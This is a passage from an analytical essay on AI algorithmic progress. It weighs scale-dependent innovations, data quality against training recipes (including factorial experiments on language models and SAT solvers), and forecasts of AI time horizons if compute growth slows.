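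### How far do the experiments reach?

Gundlach's team trained LSTMs with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so their 2023 estimate extrapolates the LSTM curve by about five orders of magnitude. Ho's main objection is that scale-dependence might itself change with scale. For example, the curves could become parallel at 10²⁰ FLOP, or diverge faster.

Even if the curves keep their shape, small errors in the exponents can change the total greatly. When the team made the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP as measured, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000-fold is within that range, so the experiments don't show that it is too high. In all these variations, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain.

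The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little on scaling LSTMs. The team tuned the learning rate separately for each design and checked that LSTMs with two layers did no better than those with one. But they say that more extensive tuning could improve how LSTMs scale. Better tuning has narrowed a gap like this before. Researchers long thought that SGD, an old method for adjusting a model's parameters, was much worse than its successor, Adam, for training Transformers. A 2025 study nearly closed that gap by using small batches and better settings.

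The experiments leave out improvements in training data and everything invented after 2023. The threefold figure for training data comes from other studies. Ho considers the omission of data improvements and later training stages an important gap. His best guess is tenfold a year, far above the 2.2-fold that the first version of the study implied.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that the usual model is wrong but suggests that researchers may have developed methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute. If compute had been scarce, they might have looked for methods that help small training runs, and perhaps found them. The scale-dependence of past innovations therefore doesn't show that future ones must be scale-dependent too.

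### Do other experiments agree?

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already divided innovations into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale. They estimated from published results that the Transformer gave a 20- to 50-fold gain and mixture-of-experts a 7- to 11-fold gain, and they classed both as compute-dependent. The gains from compute-independent innovations were much smaller, such as 1.7-fold for rotary embeddings, a newer way of encoding word order.

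They then tested several innovations on versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters:

| Innovation | Their classification | Gain, smaller model | Gain, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
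| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

A gain below 1 means the innovation made training less efficient. The first two innovations became less harmful in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues expected. But the supposedly scale-independent innovations lost much of their benefit, so their gains also depended on scale, in the opposite direction.

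I would not read much into the exact numbers. The two models differ in size by only a factor of about two, and the researchers trained both for a twelfth of the steps needed for full training. The gain of 0.96 for sparse attention in the larger model also conflicts with their definition of the gain. It should be above 1, because the model reached a lower loss with sparse attention than the standard version did.

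Newer work on optimizers, the methods that adjust a model's parameters during training, also finds that gains can shrink or grow with scale. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that Muon, a popular recent optimizer, beats the standard AdamW by less as models grow. The advantage of a new optimizer called ADANA also shrank with one setting, but it grew with another, saving about 40% of the compute. So how researchers tune an innovation can affect whether its advantage grows or shrinks with scale.

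The gains from other changes to the Transformer grow slowly with scale. The best change in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) gave a 1.55-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP. Together, these experiments are good evidence that gains often change with scale, but much weaker evidence that larger models usually gain more.

Mertens and colleagues found that technical progress had its largest effects below the frontier. This seems to contradict Gundlach's team, but the two studies measure different things. The small models in Mertens's study are recent commercial and open models, which can benefit from better data and larger teacher models. Gundlach's team used much smaller models and measured how well different designs learned from the same kind of text.

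### Why several estimates agree on about threefold a year

Several well-known estimates put algorithmic progress at about three- or fourfold a year. Byrnes compares three of them and argues that they agree only by coincidence, because they measure different things.

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the training compute needed to predict text equally well halves about every eight months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. Amodei included ways of running models more efficiently on their hardware, and Byrnes suspects that this leads to double counting. For example, a company's chips might run at 60% of their maximum speed until it buys a larger cluster and communication problems cut this to 40%. If engineers then restore it to 60%, the company might count a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, although an outsider would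 see only an increase in compute. Multiplying that gain by the increase in compute would count the same improvement twice. Byrnes is guessing at how Amodei reached his figure, which Amodei didn't explain in detail.

The third estimate is about using models rather than training them. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) studied how quickly the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They focused on open models, since competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they found a reduction of about threefold a year.

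That figure depends heavily on the choice of models:

| Open models included | GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | AIME (competition maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Only those that no earlier model beat on both price and score | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| All | 0.85× (0.43–1.7) | 1.9× (0.96–3.6) |

The brackets show 90% intervals. With all models included, the estimate for science questions is below 1, meaning the cost of a given score rose slightly after adjusting for hardware. The researchers prefer the first row because buyers usually want the cheapest model that is good enough, and because developers often optimise for other things, such as speed. The first row is suitable for studying the best available price, but it selects models by their results, so the threefold rate doesn't describe the typical open model.

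Cheaper answers don't necessarily mean more efficient training. Under the scaling law from the first section, a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 200 billion tokens has the same loss as one with 2.5 billion parameters trained on about 930 billion tokens. The smaller model costs roughly a quarter as much to run but takes 16% more compute to train. Switching to it would count as nearly fourfold progress in *The Price of Progress* and as a slight decline in efficiency in Ho and colleagues' study.

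In another example from Byrnes, costs fell at a similar rate for different reasons. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and seven years later the nanochat project matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold, or by half every nine months. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, roughly attributes sixfold of this to cheaper hardware, eightfold to better data, 2.5-fold to running the hardware more efficiently and fivefold to better learning algorithms. On those guesses, learning algorithms improved by only about 26% a year.

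## Do the gains come from better data or better model design?

Byrnes guesses that better data contributed more than better learning algorithms to the fall in GPT-2's training cost. Records of released models can't settle the question, because developers nearly always change the recipe and the training data together. The same problem arose with compute and algorithms in stories A and B.

Data is harder to measure than compute because the usual measure, the number of tokens, ignores what the tokens contain. As *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (Liu, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) points out, a trillion tokens of the word "the" would count as much as a trillion tokens of anything else. A regression whose only measure of data is the token count will attribute gains from better data to whichever variable represents algorithms, usually the date. Similarly, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* attributes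 about 45% of progress in image classification to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data, but the 10% covers only larger datasets. Any gain from better-chosen or better-labelled images is counted under algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data as a separate driver of progress but gives no separate rate for improvements in data quality.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues included information about what the training data contain in their study of 92 released models. But the study is still observational, and a team that chooses its data carefully probably tunes its models carefully too, so the two effects are hard to separate.

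### The argument that it is mostly data

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that a large part of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. In his experience, few recent changes to architectures or training methods have had a large effect. The main exception he gives is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which depends on having suitable problems. Over the same period, developers moved from barely curated web pages to filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do.

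Millidge's best example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. He also thinks that a model of GPT-4's size trained on GPT-3's data would be much worse than GPT-4, even if there had been enough of that data. Developers spend heavily on data too. He puts the revenue of the data-labelling companies Scale AI and Surge AI at around $1 billion each, and as far as he can tell, most of it comes from AI developers.

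Millidge admits he is relying on experience rather than detailed evidence. Qwen3's dataset is both larger and better than Llama 2's, so comparing them can't separate the effect of data quality from the effects of data quantity and compute. Probably nobody has trained the model in his GPT-4 example. Developers' spending on data shows that they expect it to help, but not how much it does. Some of the gain may also be limited to benchmarks, since data aimed at them can raise scores more than ability.

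Even so, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls Millidge's argument the best one for this position. In it, Anson Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the newer model would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two don't look different enough to explain that gain. He thinks synthetic data and distillation could account for much of it. But some studies tried to exclude models trained in these ways and still found very fast progress, so he isn't convinced that the two methods explain enough of the gain.

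Millidge suggested an experiment that would help separate the effects of data and model design. Researchers would use a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe to train models, each once on 2022 data and once on 2025 data, with the same compute every time.

### Crossing the old with the new

Millidge's proposal is a factorial experiment, in which researchers test every combination of the versions of two or more factors. With two versions of each, there are four results. They show whether the gain from one factor depends on the other, which researchers can't learn by starting from the old system and changing one thing at a time. This dependence is called an interaction:

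interaction = both new − only data new − only recipe new + both old

If the interaction is zero, the two gains add up to the total, and each factor has a definite share. Otherwise, better data help more with one recipe than with the other, and the shares depend on which change we count first.

The clearest example comes from outside machine learning. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) studied SAT solvers, which are programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true. Both the solvers and the computers had improved enormously over two decades. They ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on both a 1999 computer and a 2019 computer, giving each solver 15 minutes per formula. The table shows the average number of formulas, out of 200, that the solvers in each group solved.

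| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

On the old computer, switching to new solvers adds 41 solved formulas. With the old solvers, switching to the new computer adds 27. Making both changes adds 138, which is 70 more than the two separate gains combined. These 70 come from the interaction between solvers and computers, so about half of the progress can't be attributed to either factor alone. If we split the interaction equally, as a Shapley value does, the solvers get 55% of the total and the computers 45%.

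Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms mattered at least as much as better hardware. That seems fair for this experiment, but the result depends on which solvers represent each period. The 1996 solver Grasp solved 73 formulas on the old computer and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved only 77 formulas on the old computer, fewer than siege solved on the new one. The researchers suspect that its design and tuning suit modern hardware. The new solvers on the old computer and the old solvers on the new one tie at 124 formulas if we count every formula that at least one solver in the group solved.

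The results also depend on the test conditions. The researchers chose formulas that were within reach of the old systems but still challenging for the new ones, and limited memory to 512 megabytes, which removed one of the new computer's advantages. A factorial experiment measures the effects of particular versions under particular conditions, so it doesn't establish how much hardware improvement is equivalent to a given software improvement in general.

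### Seven recipes and seven datasets

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author J. Han reported an experiment of this kind on language models. They chose one published recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully documented open model, and include changes to the optimizer, normalisation, activation function and encoding of word order. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, is far larger, and its text was selected by a classifier trained to predict which data improve a model.

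Patel and Han trained models from scratch at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. For each budget, they tried several ways of splitting compute between parameters and data, and kept the best. All the models used the same tokenizer, context length and batch size.

They measured capability with OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. They couldn't use the loss on one fixed text, because a model has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. Gundlach's team left data out of the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* partly because of this problem. Loss and benchmarks can also rank datasets differently. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025), models with a billion parameters did better on benchmarks when trained on higher-quality data, but medium-quality data gave the lowest validation loss.

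To calculate compute-equivalent gains, Patel and Han took a score that an older dataset or recipe reached and found the smallest budget at which a newer one reached it too. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, these were the gains from 2019 to 2025:

| What changed | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | 15× (own calculation) | 1.57× |

They also trained every combination of the seven recipes and seven datasets once, with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. They then predicted each of the 49 scores by adding an effect for the recipe and an effect for the dataset. These predictions explained 88% of the variance in the scores. Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, so developers don't need a particular dataset to benefit from a better recipe.

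### Why 12 times 3.7 came to 15

If the gains were independent in terms of compute, they would multiply to about 44-fold. But the joint gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years. One standard deviation either way in Patel and Han's joint rate gives a range of 11-fold to 20-fold, so rounding can't explain the gap.

The two findings are compatible because one is about test scores and the other is about compute. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, a gain in score is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(gain/slope), where the slope is the number of points the newer system gains from ten times as much compute. Suppose better data add 5.4 points, a better recipe adds 2.8, and both together add exactly 8.2. With a slope of 5, better data are equivalent to 10^(5.4/5), or 12 times as much compute, and the better recipe to 3.6 times as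 much. The joint gain is equivalent to 44 times as much compute if the system with both improvements also has a slope of 5, but to 10^(8.2/7), or 15 times as much, if its slope is 7.

In this invented example, the effects on scores add exactly, but the compute gains don't multiply. The new system's score rises more with each extra unit of compute, so it also falls more when compute is cut. It therefore returns to the old score after a smaller cut than you would expect from multiplying the separate gains.

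Different slopes may not be the whole explanation. The grid and the compute gains were measured at different budgets. Patel and Han's method also uses the smallest budget that reaches a given score, so one lucky run can inflate a gain. There may also be a real interaction, with better data and better recipes partly solving the same problem for a small model.

The 88% figure doesn't rule out a large interaction. The same kind of additive model, fitted to the four averages in the SAT table, explains 89% of the variance, even though half of the progress there came from the interaction. An additive model can fit most of a grid well and still be badly wrong about the corner where everything is new, which is the one that matters for total progress.

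The shares of progress are therefore less certain than the headline ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 suggests. Suppose Patel and Han measured each gain with the other factor at its 2019 version. If developers had improved the data first, data would account for 92% of the total 15-fold gain on a logarithmic scale. If they had improved the recipe first, the gain from data would have been only about fourfold (15/3.7), or 52% of the total. The two shares average 72%, and data contributed at least half in either order, which supports Millidge's view for models of this size on these tests.

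### How much could noise and tuning change?

Patel and Han ran each combination in the grid only once, so they can't tell an interaction from random variation between training runs. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) shows that such variation can look like an interaction. The paper tested whether removing part of a model's attention mechanism changed the relative benefit of two ways of preparing the data. The models with and without that part used the same random seed, but the program drew its random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 blocks of parameters they shared had different starting values. The estimated interaction was −0.69. With the starting values copied from one model to the other, it was +0.07 and indistinguishable from zero.

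The 12.0-fold and 3.7-fold figures are less exposed to this problem, because Patel and Han used at least three seeds for each point on the underlying curves. But they tuned little besides the learning rate, and they expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars show. Poor tuning can bias the result in either direction, depending on whether it hurts the old or the new recipe more. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) gives an example of how much tuning can matter. Developers of new optimizers had claimed to save 29–50% of training compared with AdamW. A later study that used well-tuned baselines found a saving of at most 9% for one class of these optimizers, in models with 1.2 billion parameters.

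The choice of test also affects the result. In Patel and Han's experiment, models trained on the Pile, a dataset that includes scientific papers, computer code, court opinions and patents, scored much lower than models trained on the older OpenWebText. They think this is because such material does little to prepare a model for OLMES, which consists mostly of questions in ordinary English. On a programming test, the Pile might have looked like an improvement over OpenWebText. Similarly, the GPT-NeoX recipe scored lower than GPT-2's at the largest budget, although it had a lower loss on one collection of educational text.

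The comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so the 3.7-fold gain for recipes leaves out the switch from LSTMs. Gundlach's team found that switch to be the largest gain. Starting in 2012 might give recipes a much larger share.

### Do the results hold for larger models?

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites an estimate that frontier developers train with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 50 million times Patel and Han's largest compute budget. Patel and Han suspect that their experiment understates the value of recipes at that scale and overstates the value of data. Many recipe improvements are meant to keep large training runs stable or fit them into memory, so they don't help a small model that would have trained without trouble. But filtering helps small models most, because they have little capacity to spare for useless data.

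Mohri and colleagues tested the second point directly. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept 2.1% of the text. They then trained models of different sizes on the unfiltered text and on each filtered version, repeating the text as many times as was useful. At low compute, the unfiltered text gave the worst results. But for models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually gave better results than all five filtered versions. Even adding documents with their words in random order eventually improved the results of the 330-million-parameter model.

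Unfiltered text beats filtered text only when compute is plentiful relative to the data. For a model with a billion parameters, the unfiltered version won after about one pass through the text when the pool held 670 million tokens, but took about ten passes when it held 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would beat one standard filter at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute of current frontier runs. That pool is 24,000 times larger than any they tested. So filtering probably still helps at the frontier, but less than it helped Patel and Han's models, which had far more text available than they could use.

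Some evidence from intermediate scales suggests that the gain from data doesn't disappear quickly. DataComp-LM, a 2024 study that Gundlach's team cite, compared datasets using 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP and claimed a tenfold gain in efficiency for its own filtered dataset. Most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another, so much of the improvement may have come from the newest filtering methods rather than from steady yearly progress.

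Synthetic data, which Patel and Han left out, may follow a different pattern. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a short stage of training on synthetic data before the main run. With 3 billion parameters, this stage raised average test scores by 1.3 points. For about 1% extra compute, it also let a model trained on 63 billion tokens slightly outperform one trained on 84 billion without the synthetic stage. With 7 billion parameters, the average gain was only 0.6 points. But the larger models were trained on about a third as many tokens per parameter, and their biggest gain came with the longest training, so size may not explain the smaller average gain. The method also differs greatly from having a strong model write textbooks or worked solutions, as some developers do.

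### What the largest comparisons suggest

Allen-Zhu's experiments are among the largest published comparisons of recipes. They consist of 64 training runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, each on one or two trillion tokens. The largest run used about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, nearly 5,000 times Patel and Han's maximum.

Among other changes, Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers, small additions that pass information directly between neighbouring tokens. In earlier tests with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, their benefit was generally smaller than the random variation between runs. With a trillion tokens, models with Canon layers outperformed standard Transformers in every matched comparison. At 8 billion parameters, they reached the standard model's final MMLU score with about 30% fewer tokens, a compute-equivalent gain of roughly 1.4. A small experiment like Patel and Han's could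 easily miss such an improvement.

However, Allen-Zhu had also switched to a better dataset and can't say whether the extra tokens or the better data made the benefit visible. If the better data did, this would be an interaction of the kind that Patel and Han found to be minor. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* provides more direct evidence of an interaction. It tested two types of model on data of three quality levels. Conventional models, which write from left to right, appeared more sensitive to quality than diffusion models, which generate text by filling in gaps.

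At this larger scale, the choice of data still seems to matter more than a single change in architecture. Allen-Zhu cites an Nvidia comparison of 8-billion-parameter models, each trained on a trillion tokens. Those trained on Nemotron-CC, a filtered dataset partly rewritten by language models, scored 3 points higher on average than those trained on DCLM, the DataComp-LM dataset, and 7 points higher than those trained on FineWeb-Edu, another heavily filtered dataset. Canon layers added 0.8 points at the same model size and token count, on a slightly different set of tests.

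But these numbers come from separate studies, and Allen-Zhu's standard Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than Nvidia's, although both had the same size, dataset and number of tokens. Differences in tuning and implementation therefore mattered nearly as much as switching from DCLM to Nemotron-CC. Tuning is part of the recipe, so comparing data only with architecture understates how much recipes matter. The three datasets also date from about 2024, so Nvidia's comparison shows how much the choice of data matters, not how much data improved over several years.

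Better data therefore probably accounts for a substantial part of what earlier sections called algorithmic progress. The evidence that it accounts for most of that progress is strong only for small models, easy tests and the years since 2019. The controlled evidence is much less informative about frontier models, whose developers use private data and many unpublished methods.

A big AI company could afford a larger factorial experiment. Allen-Zhu estimates that an 8-billion-parameter run costs roughly $100,000. Crossing one old and one new recipe with one old and one new dataset, with three seeds for each combination, would take 12 runs and cost about $1.2 million. Repeating the experiment with smaller models would show whether the relative gains from recipe and data change with compute. *DataDecide* (2025) already provides part of what researchers would need for the data side. It released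 models trained on each of 25 datasets at several scales, so researchers can check whether the datasets that look best in small runs still look best in larger ones.

Patel and Han think reinforcement learning produced many of the gains of the past two years, but neither their experiment nor Allen-Zhu's includes it. It would need its own grid, in which researchers could cross old and new training problems with old and new learning algorithms. They would also have to vary the base model, because a model must already solve some of the problems before reinforcement learning has any successes to strengthen.

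## Would AI progress slow if compute growth slowed?

Developers find better recipes and data through research, much of which runs on the same chips as training. Slower compute growth would therefore mean smaller training runs and fewer experiments than there would otherwise have been. There is very little evidence about the combined effect, because OpenAI's total compute for research and training rose along a fairly straight exponential from 2018 to 2025, with no slowdown to study. A forecast therefore has to come from a model.

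Whitfill, Snodin and Becker set out the most explicit model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They conclude that if compute growth halved, growth in METR's time horizon would halve too.

### From compute growth to horizon growth

The first step treats the time horizon as a function of effective compute:

time horizon = F(A × C)

C is the compute in the final training run, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. Then

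growth of horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where growth means the yearly change in the natural logarithm.

The second step says where A comes from. It uses a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

growth of A = constant × Eˣ / Aᶻ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and more of it speeds up progress. Dividing by Aᶻ means that each improvement is harder to find than the last. Suppose E grows steadily. If A grew too slowly, the top of the fraction would outgrow the bottom and progress would speed up, and if A grew too fast, progress would slow down. So the growth of A settles at the rate where top and bottom rise equally fast:

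growth of A = r × growth of E, with r = x/z

This r is the returns to research from the first section, with research effort measured in experimental compute. The last step assumes that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research and development (R&D) compute. C and E then grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + r) × growth of R&D compute

In an appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use γ = 0.454 and r = 0.95. With those values, ten times as much compute makes the horizon 7.7 times as long. Larger training runs contribute a factor of 2.8, and better algorithms contribute a factor of 2.7.

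Algorithms contribute almost half of the growth, as in story B. But here, once compute stops growing, algorithmic progress gradually fades instead of continuing as it does in story B, so the long-run forecast is the same as in story A. By our own calculation, if compute stopped growing tomorrow and x were 1, algorithmic progress would fall from 3.5-fold a year (their estimate of the current rate) to about 1.7-fold after one year and 1.3-fold after three.

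### Which steps are data

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The horizon grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025 | METR's data, though growth seems to have sped up around 2024 |
| OpenAI's R&D compute grew at a constant rate from 2018 to 2025 | Tax filings and spending estimates, converted to FLOP with guesses about chips, prices and utilisation |
| Better algorithms multiply the value of compute equally at every scale | Assumption, which scale-dependent innovations would break |
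| Algorithmic progress depends only on experimental compute and existing algorithms | Assumption |
| Training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute | Assumption |
| γ stays the same after 2025 | Assumption, with some support from model families |

The two rows of data can't establish proportionality. They describe two straight lines, and story B would also produce two straight lines.

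The fourth row matters most. The equation has no term for researchers, so the model rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems do research and improve their own software. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker call this assumption contestable. Their result holds only if compute is the real bottleneck or no such loop has begun.

The fifth row is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and one of the paper's appendices assumes that training takes only a tenth of the total. If training runs stopped growing while experiments expanded enough to keep the total on trend, the horizon would grow only about 54% as fast as with balanced growth, using the values above (own calculation). Total compute alone therefore isn't enough to make a forecast.

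### Adding researchers to the model

In another appendix, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model algorithmic progress as depending on both experimental compute and research labour. They give labour a weight of 0.67 and compute 0.33, estimates for OpenAI that the next section examines, and assume that OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year. They calculate that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. If the same shortage of money also slowed hiring, the cut would be closer to 50%.

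A modest change is what we'd expect, because human staff grow slowly compared with compute. The result is very different if the labour isn't human. We used the appendix's formula to calculate the long-run doubling time of the horizon in four cases:

| R&D compute per year | Research labour per year | Horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | 1.6× | 8 months |
| 2.1× (half the growth rate) | 1.6× | 14 months |
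| No growth | 1.6× | 5 years |
| No growth | 10× | 12 months |

In the last row, AI systems multiply research labour tenfold every year, and progress continues at a good pace with no extra compute. That may be impossible with a fixed stock of chips, because AI researchers run on chips too. They would have to use much less compute or get much better at research each year. But the forecast depends far more on whether AI can multiply research labour this way than on how many people OpenAI hires.

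### The test on Llama and Qwen

The paper tests empirically whether γ is constant and independent of the algorithms. If it is, a plot of log horizon against log compute should be a straight line within each model family, with the same slope in every family.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker checked this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores. This gave them 30 data points. After they allowed each combination of model family and benchmark its own level, one shared slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation.

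The points levelled off somewhat at high compute, possibly because all the Llama 3.1 models trained on the same text, so the largest had little data for their size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the amount that an ideal mix of parameters and data would have needed to reach the same loss, and R² rose to 0.949. A curve that flattens at high compute fit even better, with an R² of 0.972.

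This is reasonable evidence that within a family, horizons rise roughly as a power of training compute over about four orders of magnitude. It provides no evidence about the equation for algorithmic progress, because experimental compute doesn't vary in the test. The result would fit Story B equally well. The 30 points also come from only two families, and the researchers don't consider this evidence decisive.

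The slope may not be the same everywhere. We can convert the LLaMA slopes in the *Rosetta Stone* paper into values of γ using its formula relating capability to time horizon. The result is 0.44 for LLaMA 3.1, very close to 0.454, but 0.66 for the first LLaMA family and 0.74 for LLaMA 2.

γ may also depend on how long the tasks are. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, it hardly rises at all. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models would have passed through the easy stretch quickly even with steady improvement, which would inflate the past growth rate that the forecast relies on.

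### The forecasts

For the main forecast, γ and r drop out:

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated future compute from OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. Projected compute grows at about its historical pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under these assumptions, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

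The delay is longer at 80% reliability because models reach that milestone later, after more time at the slower growth rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%, a gap of about two and a half doublings. Those doublings take 17 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, but 34 months if they come after a slowdown that halves that growth rate.

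The delays are longer with the curve that flattens at high compute. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability then arrives seven years late instead of two, because developers also have to overcome diminishing returns.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Growth in training compute has already slowed once without a slowdown in capability gains, at least for the models at the top of the rankings. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most about 1.6-fold a year, while compute for the largest runs grew fivefold a year. If time horizons simply followed the training compute of the best models, their doubling time should have lengthened from seven months to about two years, but it got shorter.

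GPT-5 is the clearest case. Each earlier GPT generation was about a hundred times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training (the main training run on text) to continue the pattern. Instead, it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released a little over five months earlier.

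Epoch AI explains this with a rough cost example. Suppose GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, the later stage that includes reinforcement learning. New reasoning techniques made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training, but tripling post-training would cost only an extra $4 million, compared with $400 million for pre-training. OpenAI had strong competitors and little time, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. Doing the same at GPT-4.5's scale would have taken more experiments and more data than OpenAI had.

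This doesn't mean pre-training had stopped working, only that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did as well as the trend predicted from its extra compute, or slightly better.

So comparing the pair doesn't show what an imposed slowdown would do. OpenAI used less compute because its methods had improved, which is the confounding that Whitfill described for observational estimates. A developer that lost access to chips would not get better methods as a result.

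### Does uncounted compute explain it?

Anson Ho noted in his essay for Epoch AI that capabilities rose over a year in which training compute grew little, and GPT-5 fits this pattern. Perhaps compute was growing in places that the usual figure leaves out.

Reinforcement learning in the final run doesn't explain why GPT-5 departs from the trend, because Epoch AI's comparison already includes post-training. Compute used for experiments is more likely to explain it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. The proportionality claim is about this total, so GPT-5 doesn't refute it outright.

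But the increase in R&D compute looks too small to explain GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4.5. GPT-5 scores 12.4 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute, that is equivalent to roughly 24 times as much training compute. In the model, a 1.8-fold rise in R&D compute should raise effective compute only about threefold. Cheaper chips would add to that, but probably not enough to close the gap.

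Compute used while answering explains some of the rest. The statistical model doesn't include the longer answers of reasoning models as a factor, so the gain from them shows up as better algorithms. It's hard to say how much of GPT-5's lead came from longer answers. If much of it did, a chip shortage would slow progress more than you would expect from the training figures, because developers would have to ration compute for answering as well as for training.

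Better data, the cause Ho favours, may explain more. He also points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same training compute, which shows that models can improve without larger training runs. But researchers developed the methods behind gpt-oss-20b while compute was growing quickly, both for experiments and for larger models that smaller ones could learn from. Holding one model's training compute fixed doesn't show what would happen if a slowdown affected everyone's research.

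### How the forecast looks in late 2026

Progress has been much faster than the forecast. Starting from GPT-5's horizon in August 2025, a seven-month doubling time would have given a horizon of about 11 hours by November 2026. By Faisal's account, the actual horizon was about a work week, which implies a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that pace, the best models would reach a one-month horizon (about 167 working hours) in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. Even if the doubling time rose to 14 months immediately, they would reach it in 2029 rather than 2033.

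ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. That is only slightly more than one doubling, so it can't explain the gap in growth rates.

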